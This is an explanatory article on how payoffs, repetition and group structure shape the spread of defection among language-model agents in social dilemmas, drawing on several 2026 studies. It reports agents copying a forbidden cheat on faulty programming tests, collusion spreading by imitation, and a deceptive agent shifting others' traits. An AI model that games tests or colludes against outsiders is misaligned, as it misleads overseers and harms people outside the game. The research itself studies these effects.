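# How the structure of a game affects whether misaligned behaviour spreads between AI agents

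## Social dilemmas and what it means for misbehaviour to spread

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting in its own interest, but the group ends up worse off than if everyone had cooperated. In overfishing, for example, each boat gains by taking a little more, but the stock collapses if every boat does so. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, describes them by their players, the actions open to each player, and the payoffs from each combination of actions. Defection is the action that benefits a player at the group's expense, and cooperation is its opposite.

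Language models now play many of these games. Developers deploy them as agents, which choose and carry out actions with little human direction, and agents with different owners increasingly deal with one another. An agent that behaves well by itself may behave worse after it meets one that misbehaves, or it may not change. The outcome could depend on the model, its instructions, or the structure of the game, meaning its payoffs, its length, and what the players can see and say.

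### How a language model plays a game

Agents receive the game as text. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) includes its full prompts, and the one for a shared-pool game is typical. The agent is told that it cannot communicate with the others, that it may contribute between 0 and 20 tokens to a pool each round, and how the pool determines payoffs. It replies with a number and a reason of at most twelve words. A program collects the ten agents' replies, calculates the payoffs and adds the result to the next prompt. The model's weights don't change during the game, so an agent's only information about earlier rounds is what the experimenters include in its prompt.

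The studies give their agents different instructions. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told each agent to maximise the points it receives. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, told their agents that they were competitive game players, and gave them one turn of free conversation before each decision. Ilami and Heydari told theirs that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high. If agents defect more in one study than in another, the wording of the instructions may explain the difference as easily as the game does.

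### Four games and their payoffs

Three of the games that recur in this research give each player two actions, cooperate or defect. Four payoffs describe the two-player version of each game. If both players cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S), so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Yet two defectors each do worse than two cooperators, because R > P. When the same players meet repeatedly, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which ensures that steady cooperation gives them more than taking turns exploiting each other.

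The Stag Hunt changes the order to R > T ≥ P > S. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A player's best reply is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, but a player who hunts the stag alone gets the lowest payoff. Chicken has the order T > R > S > P. Two drivers head towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. A player who is sure to face a defector therefore does best to cooperate by swerving.

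Chang and colleagues used all three games in groups of three agents, scoring each pair of players separately, with these payoffs:

| Game | Order | R (both cooperate) | T (defect against a cooperator) | P (both defect) | S (cooperate against a defector) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 6 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

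The Public Goods Game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. Each of N players holds some tokens and decides how many to pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r and divides it equally among all the players, whoever paid. A player's payoff is then

tokens kept + (r / N) × total pool.

The fraction r / N, called the marginal per-capita return, is what a player gets back from each token they contribute. The game is a dilemma when r is greater than 1 but smaller than N, because each token then grows in the pool but returns less than one token to its contributor.

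*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a game with ten players and a multiplier of 3. Each token contributed becomes three, which are split equally among all ten players, so the contributor loses 0.7 of a token overall and the other nine gain 2.7 between them. Suppose each player starts a round with 10 tokens. If all ten contribute everything, the pool grows from 100 to 300 and each player ends with 30. If one of them defects and contributes nothing, that player ends with 37 and the other nine with 27 each. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 10, but a lone contributor who puts in everything ends with 3 while the defectors get 13 each. Withholding a token gains a player 0.7 in each case, so within a single round another player's defection does not change which choice earns the most.

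### Spread as a difference between two groups

A group of agents can defect in 80 per cent of their moves without influencing one another. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among language models, that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas that they play only once. Kundu and colleagues found that eight of nine models defected essentially every time in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and the exception was the older GPT-4o. In a single simultaneous round, no agent has seen another agent move, so none of this defection can have spread from a co-player.

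A rising rate of misbehaviour is not conclusive evidence of spread either. In Hu and colleagues' games without a planted agent, the agents began by contributing roughly 55 per cent of their wealth, and the share fell by about three percentage points a round. They may have been reacting to one another's shrinking contributions, or each may equally have worked out separately that contributing lowers its own payoff. Ten copies of one model that read nearly the same prompt will often change their behaviour together even if they do not influence one another.

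Spread, in the sense that matters here, is an increase in one agent's defection caused by another agent's defection. Measuring it takes a comparison. Experimenters run the game with a planted agent, which they have programmed, prompted or trained to defect, and run it again with an ordinary agent in that seat. Then

spread = defection rate with the planted defector − defection rate without it,

where both rates cover only the agents that nobody planted. The seat has to stay filled in the comparison group, because removing a player changes the game: with nine players instead of ten, a multiplier of 3 returns 0.33 per token rather than 0.3. The ordinary agents also need room to get worse. Where they defect every time without provocation, a planted defector cannot raise the rate, and a measured spread of zero then says little about how easily they would follow a bad example.

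Including planted agents in the average exaggerates how far their behaviour spreads. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents played a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma with and without planted agents instructed to defect persistently. Groups running on GPT-5.5 cooperated in 95.4 per cent of moves without the planted agents and in 83.0 per cent with them. The published rate covers all agents, and the default design has five planted agents among 104. Assuming that the default applied and that the planted agents never cooperated, the average would have dropped to about 90.8 per cent even if the other 99 agents had not changed their behaviour. Under the same assumptions, the ordinary agents' cooperation fell from 95.4 to about 87.2 per cent, a drop of about 8 points rather than the 12 in the published averages. Hu and colleagues, who planted agents that always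 contribute everything, avoided this problem by excluding them from the analysis.

Keeping the planted agent's behaviour fixed also matters. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes groups of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent in a game of contributions to a common fund. Qwen defected completely on its own, yet cooperation in these mixed groups was 99.5 per cent over 20 rounds. Defection did not spread, most likely because Qwen itself stopped defecting when grouped with cooperative agents. An experiment like this can show which side influenced the other, but not how the Claude agents would have responded to a player that kept defecting.

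The same logic applies to misbehaviour outside games. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between a spontaneous first violation, contagion (in which an agent is exposed to a violation and then continues it), and recovery. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much the distinction between the first two can matter. Agents solved programming problems that contained a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Among agents running on one model, 44 per cent cheated when the shared record of teammates' work contained no cheat, and 96 per cent cheated when it contained one accepted cheat. The 52-point difference is the effect of contagion. For another model, GPT-4.1, the figures were 9 and 86 per cent, so nearly all of its cheating came from exposure.

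### Four routes from one agent's defection to another's

A measured difference shows that defection spread, but not how. Defection can spread in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

A defector may change the other players' best reply. In Ilami and Heydari's ten-player Stag Hunt, hunting the stag yields 20 if all ten players join in and nothing otherwise, while hunting a hare always yields 12. If one player reliably hunts hares, the other nine get nothing from hunting the stag, so an agent that switches to hares is responding correctly to the payoffs. An agent that retaliates defects because a particular player defected against it, either to punish that player or to deter it from defecting again. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind, cooperates in the first round and then repeats whatever the other player did last. An agent that imitates sees an action in its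 context and produces the same action, even if it has nothing to gain and no one has wronged it. Finally, an encounter with a defector may leave a lasting change in the agent's dispositions, so that it treats later partners worse even though they have done nothing to it.

The most obvious experiment, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a player who always defects, cannot distinguish between these routes. An agent that starts by cooperating and then switches to defection may have noticed that cooperation earns it nothing, or it may be retaliating or copying the other player. The record of moves would look the same in each case.

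Changing the payoffs helps distinguish an agent that chooses its best reply from one that retaliates or imitates. In Chicken, with the numbers given above, an agent facing a steady defector earns 2 by yielding and 0 by defecting. An agent choosing its best reply will therefore yield, while one that retaliates or imitates will defect even though it earns less. The Stag Hunt provides a further test, because the best reply depends on what the partner will do next, while retaliation depends on what the partner has already done. If the planted agent defects once and then credibly commits to hunting stag, an agent choosing its best reply will return to the stag at once and earn 4. If the agent hunts hare instead, it earns one point less, and retaliation becomes the more plausible explanation.

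Researchers can distinguish retaliation from imitation by observing how an agent treats third parties. To retaliate, an agent must know who defected and be able to act against that player, whereas to imitate, it only needs to see the defection. An agent that becomes more likely to defect after reading about a defection in a group it will never meet is not punishing anybody, and if the payoffs in its own game are unchanged, its best reply hasn't changed either.

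Ilami and Heydari offer a statistical test that partly distinguishes copying from strategic response. They let each agent see the past moves of some randomly chosen players, then estimated how much its next change of action depended on the players it could see, the players it could not see, and its own previous action. Comparing visible with invisible players removes any trend that the whole group shares. In their Public Goods Game, the coefficient on visible players was 0.38, so agents moved towards what they saw. In a congestion game, where a bar is worth visiting only if fewer than 70 per cent of the players go, the coefficient was −0.10, so agents moved away from what they saw. Blind imitation would have produced a positive coefficient there too, so payoffs evidently shaped the response. The Public Goods Game result is harder to interpret, because an agent that gives less after seeing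 others give less may be copying them or may be refusing to be exploited. All of these estimates come from a single small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

Whether a defector has changed an agent's disposition can be tested only after the defector is gone. Hu and colleagues ran this kind of test with planted players who contributed generously. After ten rounds, they told each agent that it would play once with nine strangers, and they kept only a summary of its beliefs from its history. Agents that had played with the planted contributors generally gave no more than agents that had not. The exception was GPT-4.1, which remained more cooperative if two in ten players had been planted contributors and everyone's contributions had been public. The test covered only good examples, and the effect of bad ones may not fade in the same way.

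Chang and colleagues looked for lasting effects of playing with a malicious agent by giving agents questionnaires on twelve traits before and after play. In uniform groups, all three players had the same neutral instructions. In mixed groups, a neutral player faced one opponent instructed to win by any means, including deception, and another instructed to value honesty and cooperation. Scores run from 0 to 1. On Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, the neutral player running on Llama 3.3 rose by 0.06 in uniform groups, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.36 in mixed groups. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose by 0.14 and 0.25. Qwen2.5 fell by 0.09 and 0.08, so almost none of its change can be attributed to the malicious player. DeepSeek's rise in uniform groups shows that a competitive game can shift an agent's answers without a malicious player, so only the excess over that baseline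 counts as spread. Even that excess may not be due to the malicious player alone, because the mixed groups also contained a benevolent player.

"Lasting" also needs qualifying where the weights do not change. Chang and colleagues' agents answered the second questionnaire with the game still in their context. Vaid tested agents both with and without the earlier conversation. When the same conversation continued with a new problem and an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39 per cent. Most of the change in disposition therefore depended on keeping the transcript.

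### Why defection is an imperfect stand-in for misalignment

Misaligned behaviour is conduct contrary to what an agent's developers or users intended. Defection in a game is easy to count, and researchers often use it as a proxy for misalignment, but an agent can defect as intended or be misaligned without defecting.

An agent that defects may be following its instructions. Kundu and colleagues ask agents to get as many points as possible, and in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. The rules also permit it. In Vaid's experiments, the instructions forbade the cheat, so an agent that copied it was breaking a rule it had read. Copying a cheat can also involve learning how to do it. A player in a game already knows how to defect, whereas an agent that sees a teammate's cheat gets working code that passes the test. Findings about how defection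 spreads in games may therefore not apply to forbidden behaviour, where an agent has to disregard a prohibition and may also have to learn a method.

Retaliation also makes it harder to tell whether misbehaviour has spread. If an agent buys supplies for a company and a seller has twice failed to deliver, refusing to pay in advance a third time counts as defection, but most employers would want the agent to do it. An agent that never retaliates earns the sucker's payoff for as long as the other side exploits it. In repeated games, the threat of retaliation also makes cooperation worthwhile for selfish players, so a population of agents that never retaliate could end up with more defection. When an ordinary agent starts to defect only against a planted defector, it is hard to say that a bad trait has spread to it. The case for contagion is stronger when the agent defects against players who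 had cooperated with it.

Cooperation can itself be the misconduct. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prisoners cooperate with each other by keeping silent, but the public may prefer that they confess. Kundu and colleagues' set of games includes the Traveler's Dilemma, which they present as a contest between two sellers who each name a price. They treat undercutting as defection and a shared high price as cooperation, but their description leaves out the customers. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), agents explicitly choose whether to collude, and collusion spreads by imitation. Whether a rise in cooperation is good depends on whether it harms people outside the game, which the payoff table does not record.

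## When payoffs make it worthwhile to follow a defector

Even an agent that never retaliates or copies others may follow a defector if the defection changes which action earns it more. In a Stag Hunt, one player's defection can make defecting the better choice for everyone else, while in Chicken it makes cooperating the better choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the standard Public Goods Game, defecting is the better choice whatever the others do, at least within a single round.

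### The best reply in a two-player game

Consider two players who each choose once, at the same time. Neither sees the other's move before choosing, so each has to rely on an estimate. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. A player who cooperates receives R with probability p and S otherwise, so cooperating earns pR + (1 − p)S on average. Defecting earns pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperation is therefore the best reply when

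p(R − T) + (1 − p)(S − P) > 0.

The difference R − T is what a player gains or loses by cooperating with a cooperator, and S − P is what the player gains or loses by cooperating with a defector. News that the other player is likely to defect lowers p. It changes the best reply only if it moves the left-hand side across zero. With the payoffs that Chang and colleagues used, the condition works out as follows:

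| Game | R, T, P, S | Average gain from cooperating | Cooperating pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 5, 1, 0 | −1 − p | never |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 3p − 2 | p is above 2/3 |
| Chicken | 6, 7, 0, 2 | 2 − 3p | p is below 2/3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores 2 points less by cooperating than by defecting if the partner cooperates, and 1 point less if the partner defects. Defecting scores higher at every value of p, so learning that the partner will defect gives a selfish player no reason to change and, if anything, weakens the incentive to defect. Such a player will have defected from the start, as nearly all the models that Kundu and colleagues tested did.

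The Stag Hunt rewards a player for doing what the other does. A player who thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability 0.9 expects 3.6 points from hunting stag and 2.9 from hunting hare. At 0.8, stag is still ahead by 3.2 to 2.8, but at 0.6, hare is ahead by 2.6 to 2.4. Even mistaken doubt about the partner can therefore lead a player to hunt hare. A player who has no doubts about the partner's goodwill, but suspects that the partner doubts theirs, should hunt hare as well. This means defection can spread before anyone has defected. Chang and colleagues describe the Stag Hunt as a dilemma of trust and coordination, and the Prisoner's Dilemma as one of greed.

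Small details of the payoffs affect how much doubt about the other player makes hunting hare the better choice. In the usual story, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in his book *The Stag Hunt* (2004), also allows a version in which hunting hare earns slightly more if the other player hunts stag, because the two then don't compete for hares. Chang and colleagues use payoffs of this kind. A lone hare hunter gets 3 points, and each player gets 2 if both hunt hare. If a hare were always worth 2, hunting stag would be the better choice whenever p exceeded 1/2, but the extra point for a lone hare hunter raises that threshold to 2/3.

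With more than two players, the outcome also depends on who plays with whom. If each player plays this Stag Hunt with several partners but must choose one action for all of them, the same condition applies, with p now being the share of partners who cooperate. In a group of eleven where everyone plays everyone, a single planted defector leaves each ordinary player with nine cooperators among ten partners, so none of them has a reason to switch. It would take four planted defectors to make the others defect.

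Suppose the same eleven players sit in a ring, and each plays only with its two neighbours and chooses the best reply to what they did in the previous round. At most one of the two partners of each player next to the planted defector cooperates, which is below the 2/3 threshold, so both of these players switch to hare. The next player on each side switches a round later, and after five rounds all ten ordinary players have switched. Chang and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by the economist Glenn Ellison that inferior strategies can spread rapidly through local interaction in this way. If players could choose a separate action for each partner, the defector would spoil only its own two games.

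A group is even more fragile when it needs everyone to take part. In Ilami and Heydari's ten-player version, with 20 points for a stag and 12 for a hare, a player should join the hunt only if the chance that all nine others will join is above 60 per cent. If the nine decide independently, each has to be about 94.5 per cent likely to join. A little doubt could therefore end the cooperation, though the theory does not predict that it will. Ilami and Heydari's agents mostly hunted the stag even when they could not see what any particular player had done.

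In Chicken, by contrast, the best reply to a steady defector is to yield, because yielding earns more than defecting in return. A planted defector should therefore make selfish players more cooperative, and the measure of spread from the previous section would be negative. This cooperation doesn't necessarily benefit the other players, since the defector collects 7 points a round while the player who yields collects 2. An agent that can convince others it will never yield therefore has a strong incentive to do so.

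### Contributions to a shared pool

In the Public Goods Game, a player who withholds one more token keeps that token but receives r / N less from the pool. The net gain, 1 − r / N, does not depend on what the others contribute. Game theorists call this version linear because each token adds the same amount to the pool's value, however much the pool already contains.

Defecting is more tempting in a larger group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked language models to write strategies for groups of 4 to 256 players. In their linear game, each player either contributes one unit or keeps it, and the multiplier is 2. A player gains 0.5 by keeping the unit in a group of 4, and 0.99 in a group of 256. In both groups, the gain is the same whether everyone else contributes or nobody does.

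A threshold removes that independence. Willis and colleagues also used a game in which contributions prevent a disaster. Every player receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and nothing from the project otherwise. Players who don't contribute keep their own unit in either case. In a group of 16, the threshold is eight contributors, and the payoffs to a single player are:

| Number of others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from withholding |
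|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 0 | 1 |
| exactly 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 or more | 2 | 3 |

Suppose that exactly eight players contribute and one of them stops. Each of the seven remaining contributors sees only six others contributing, so their best reply is to stop too. Each of the eight players who had been withholding sees seven contributors, so their best reply is to start contributing. If one of them acts first, the project recovers. If another contributor leaves first, only six remain and no single player can rescue the project, so nobody gains by contributing. In a project that needs every member, such as the ten-player Stag Hunt, there is nobody to replace a defector.

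All this can influence a player only if they know roughly how many others will contribute. A contribution changes the outcome only when exactly seven others contribute, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of exactly seven is above one half. If each of the 15 others contributes independently with the same probability, the chance of exactly seven contributing is at most about 20 per cent, whatever that probability is. In a group of four, where one other contributor is needed, the maximum is 44 per cent. A selfish player with such vague expectations should withhold, and would still do so after learning of one more defector.

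The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the same problem in elections. A supporter who expects few others to vote thinks their own vote is futile, and one who expects many to vote thinks it is unnecessary. When supporters have little information about each other, staying at home pays more at every expected turnout, as in the linear game. Good information therefore lets players in a threshold game see when a contribution is worth making, but it also means that a defection can discourage players who had been contributing.

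If a single contributor is enough, another player's defection can only make contributing more attractive. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of language models' social behaviour, includes a Volunteer's Dilemma with five players. Everyone receives 8 points if at least one player volunteers, and each volunteer loses 3. Volunteering therefore always earns 5, while waiting earns 8 if someone else volunteers and nothing otherwise. Suppose the other four each volunteer independently with the same probability. Volunteering then earns more on average than waiting as long as that probability is below about 22 per cent. If one of the four is known never to volunteer, the limit for the remaining three rises to about 28 per cent.

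Diminishing returns have a similar effect without a sharp threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Brennan and Brooks that, in a more realistic public good, each additional contribution adds less value. Suppose a contribution costs 1, and the first is worth 1.2 to every player and the second 0.8. A player whose colleague contributes loses 0.2 by contributing too, but gains 0.2 by taking over if the colleague stops. Whether defection spreads in a shared project may therefore depend on how the project's value grows with contributions, and not only on whether it is a public good.

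### Strategic complements and substitutes

Economists have general terms for these differences. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1983 working paper published as a journal article in 1985, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer studied firms that compete in several markets at once. They call the firms' products strategic complements if one firm's aggression, such as cutting its price or raising its output, raises its rivals' marginal profitability, and strategic substitutes if it lowers it. Marginal profitability is the extra profit a rival would get from becoming slightly more aggressive itself. A price cut often makes it more worthwhile for a rival to cut its price too, while extra output pushes down the market price and usually leaves rivals with less reason to expand.

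In a social dilemma, defection takes the place of aggression. A player gains T − R by defecting against a cooperator and P − S by defecting against a defector. In Chang and colleagues' Stag Hunt, the other player's defection raises this gain from −1 to 2, so defections are strategic complements. In Chicken, it lowers the gain from 1 to −2, so they are strategic substitutes. In the linear Public Goods Game, they are neither, because the gain from withholding a token is 1 − r / N however many others defect. A threshold game has both effects. Another player's defection raises the gain from withholding if it leaves the group short of the threshold, and lowers it if it removes the last spare contributor.

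One defection makes another worthwhile only if it turns the gain from defecting from negative to positive. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs R = 3, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, the gain rises from 1 against a cooperator to 2 against a defector, but defecting is the better choice in both cases. In Chang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain falls from 2 to 1, so the defections are strategic substitutes, but defecting is still the best reply in both cases.

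The size of the gain from defecting can still matter if agents want something besides points. An agent might value cooperating for its own sake as much as it values 1.5 points. With the payoffs 3, 4, 2, 0, it would cooperate with cooperators, because it gives up only 1 point by doing so, and defect against defectors, because it would give up 2 points by cooperating with them. With Chang and colleagues' payoffs, it would cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. Two experiments that both use a Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore find opposite responses to a planted defector. In a linear Public Goods Game, such an agent would ignore the others' contributions, because it always gives up the same number of points by contributing a token.

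### What one-round payoffs leave unexplained

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the linear Public Goods Game, a selfish player does best by defecting whatever the others do, so defection should not spread from one selfish player to another. Many models behave differently when they play repeatedly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured how 25 models responded to the other player's last move in cooperation games, most of them Prisoner's Dilemmas and Public Goods Games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. If it had considered only the current round, it would have defected in both cases. GPT-5 Nano came close to doing so, with cooperation rates of 2.1 and 1.0 per cent.

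Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, cooperating 14.3 per cent of the time after cooperation and 22.2 per cent after defection. Affonso found no known strategy that matches this. The payoffs may explain it. Affonso's standard Prisoner's Dilemma also uses 3, 5, 1 and 0, so cooperating loses 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. An agent that makes fewer mistakes when they lose more points would tend to cooperate more with defectors. The published rates combine several games, though, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

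Ilami and Heydari's estimates of how agents respond to the players they can see only partly fit the one-round analysis. In the Stag Hunt, agents moved towards the behaviour they saw, with a coefficient of 0.66, as expected from the game's payoffs. But they also followed one another in the linear Public Goods Game, where they have no reason to do so in a single round.

If agents want only points, something other than the current round's payoffs must cause them to respond to a defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the linear Public Goods Game. In a repeated game, an agent may cooperate now to secure its partner's cooperation in later rounds, and a defection can remove that reason to cooperate. The agent may also take a defection as a sign of how others will play later, or it may simply imitate the defector.

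Imitation can also happen among the people who deploy agents. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who compare results and tend to copy the model and instructions of a user whose agent has earned more. In a linear Public Goods Game, a defector always earns one unit more than a cooperator in the same group, so defecting looks like the better choice even though the group would earn more if everyone cooperated. In the larger groups, selfish instructions spread to most of the simulated agents without any agent having to change its best reply, and total earnings were low.

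The one-round calculation also assumes that a player can infer nothing about the other's choice from its own. That is doubtful for two copies of the same model. Kundu and colleagues told agents how similar they were to their partner in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent, and all six reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. In their reasoning, some treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the partner would otherwise defect.

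With the payoffs 3, 5, 1, 0 and a probability b of a matching choice, an agent that reasons this way expects 3b from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if b is above 1/3. A few of the agents assumed instead that a partner who did not match would do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 5/7. An agent that cooperates for this reason could be swayed by a defection even in a one-shot game, because if it learns that a copy of itself has defected against someone else, it has reason to expect the same from the copy it is about to play. GPT-5.4 mini would not be swayed this way, since it defected at every level of similarity, often on the grounds that it had no control over the other agent's decision.

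## Retaliation in pairs and in groups

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, another player's defection gives a selfish player no new reason to defect, but it does when the game is repeated. If two players expect to meet again, each can cooperate on condition that the other does, and the threat of losing that cooperation may keep both cooperating. If one defects anyway, the other carries out the threat by defecting in return, so defection spreads. How far it spreads depends on whether players can retaliate against the defector alone or only against the whole group.

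### How repetition sustains cooperation

Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ (delta) that the players will meet for another. The harshest threat is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call grim trigger: a player cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects in every later round. Two players who follow this rule cooperate throughout, and each expects to earn

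R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects in the first round gets T once. The other player then defects for good, so the defector does best to go on defecting too, and expects

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating pays at least as well if R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, when a game lasts ten rounds on average, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns about 5.7. Economists call δ the discount factor, and it can also measure how much players value later points compared with present ones.

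Wolitzky's survey of the theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), gives a more general version. The one-time gain from defecting must be no larger than δ / (1 − δ) times what the defector loses in each later round. Here the gain is 2 points and the loss is 2 points a round, so δ / (1 − δ) must be at least 1.

Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players always defect, each is making the best reply to the other, whatever the value of δ. The argument also depends on the players not knowing which round will be the last, because in a known last round there is no later cooperation to lose.

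When players retaliate permanently, even an accidental defection ends cooperation. If an experimenter makes one player defect once, the partner's defection rate goes from 0 to 100 per cent for the rest of the game. That is the most spread a pair can show by the measure used here, but the partner is only carrying out the threat that made cooperation worthwhile.

### Tit-for-tat and its echoes

Tit-for-tat is milder because it only repeats the other player's last move, so it cooperates again after a defector returns to cooperation. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) devotes a chapter to the strategy's success in computer tournaments.

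Forgiveness weakens the threat of retaliation. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once, accept one round of retaliation, and earn T + δS over the two rounds instead of R + δR. With the payoffs above, this is unprofitable only if δ is at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 under permanent retaliation.

Even so, tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly when both players use it. In this example, player A defects by accident in round 2:

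| Round | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates |
| 3 | cooperates | defects |
| 4 | defects | cooperates |
| 5 | cooperates | defects |

Each player keeps copying the other's last move, so after the original mistake they take turns defecting for as long as they play, unless another mistake occurs. They earn an average of 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If a second mistake turns a cooperative move into a defection, both players defect every round until one cooperates by mistake. When mistakes in both directions are equally likely, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four combinations of moves, however rare the mistakes are. Each player then cooperates half the time and earns an average of 2.25 points a round, the same as if each chose every move by tossing a coin.

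In Affonso's measurements, Claude Opus 4.6 played close to tit-for-tat, except that it defected about 7 per cent of the time after the other player cooperated. If two players responded to each other's last move at exactly these rates, their cooperation would fall from 100 per cent towards about 38 per cent, even with no planted defector. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a small chance of defecting against a cooperator can greatly reduce cooperation in a pair that retaliates reliably.

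A player can end a cycle of retaliation by sometimes forgiving a defection. If both players forgive one defection in three, a single mistake leads to two retaliatory defections on average before cooperation resumes. But a player this forgiving also cooperates in a third of its rounds with a partner who always defects, and gets nothing in those rounds.

### One defector among four players

In this example, one of four players always defects. In the first version of the game, every pair plays its own Prisoner's Dilemma, and the ordinary players use tit-for-tat separately against each partner. From round 2, the three pairs that include the defector settle into mutual defection, while the other three keep cooperating. Each ordinary player then defects in a third of its moves, always against the defector. An experimenter who looked only at the ordinary players' overall defection rate would report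 that defection had spread by 33 percentage points, although none of them had defected against a cooperator.

Now let the same four players share a pool. Each has 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pool returns 0.4 to each player. A player can't withhold contributions from the defector alone, so the nearest equivalent of tit-for-tat is to match the average of what the three groupmates gave in the previous round. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* lists a group version of this kind under the name proportional tit-for-tat. The ordinary players start by contributing everything. In round 2 they match the average of 20, 20 and 0, which is 13.3, and their contributions keep falling by a third each round:

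| Round | Contribution of each ordinary player | Earnings of each ordinary player | Earnings of the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 22.7 | 36 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 21.8 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 21.2 | 27.1 |

If the ordinary players had reacted only to the defector, they would have kept giving 13.3. The rest of the decline comes from their reactions to one another. Each sees its groupmates giving less and gives less too, though those groupmates had only been responding to the defector. By round 6, the defector has earned less in total than it would have with full cooperation, at 32 a round, but the other three have been losing since round 1.

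In a group of N players, each ordinary player has N − 1 groupmates, of whom one gives nothing and N − 2 give the same amount as it does. Contributions are therefore multiplied each round by

(N − 2) / (N − 1).

In a group of two the factor is zero, which is ordinary tit-for-tat. With four players it is 2/3, and contributions halve in less than two rounds. With ten it is 8/9, and halving takes about six rounds. With a hundred, halving takes about 68. One defector therefore lowers contributions more slowly in a larger group, and a ten-round experiment could miss most of the effect. But the other players' total contribution falls by the same amount in the following round at any group size. Nine players who each give 2.2 tokens less withhold 20 in total, as do three who each give 6.7 less. With k defectors the factor becomes (N − 1 − k) / (N − 1), so in large groups the speed of the decline depends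 mainly on the share of defectors.

A single lapse has a limited effect in the pool. If the defector gives nothing in round 1 and then matches the others like everyone else, the group's total stays at 60 tokens, a quarter less than if no one had defected, and each of the four players eventually gives about 15.

These results assume that the ordinary players all begin with full contributions, see what the others gave, remember one round, and match the average exactly, without mistakes or attempts to predict what comes next. In the paired version, they must also recognise each partner and be free to treat each one differently. A player who had to choose one action for all three partners would face much the same problem as in the pool. If players can contribute only everything or nothing, the outcome depends on how many defectors they tolerate. A single defector ends all cooperation in one round,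 even in a group of a hundred, if the others require every groupmate to cooperate, but has no effect if they tolerate one defector.

### Conditional cooperation in people

People in such a group tend to follow the average, though not all of them do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students at the University of Zurich play a Public Goods Game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. Each student chose a contribution and then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll then picked one member of each group, whose actual contribution was set by their table, so the answers could cost real money.

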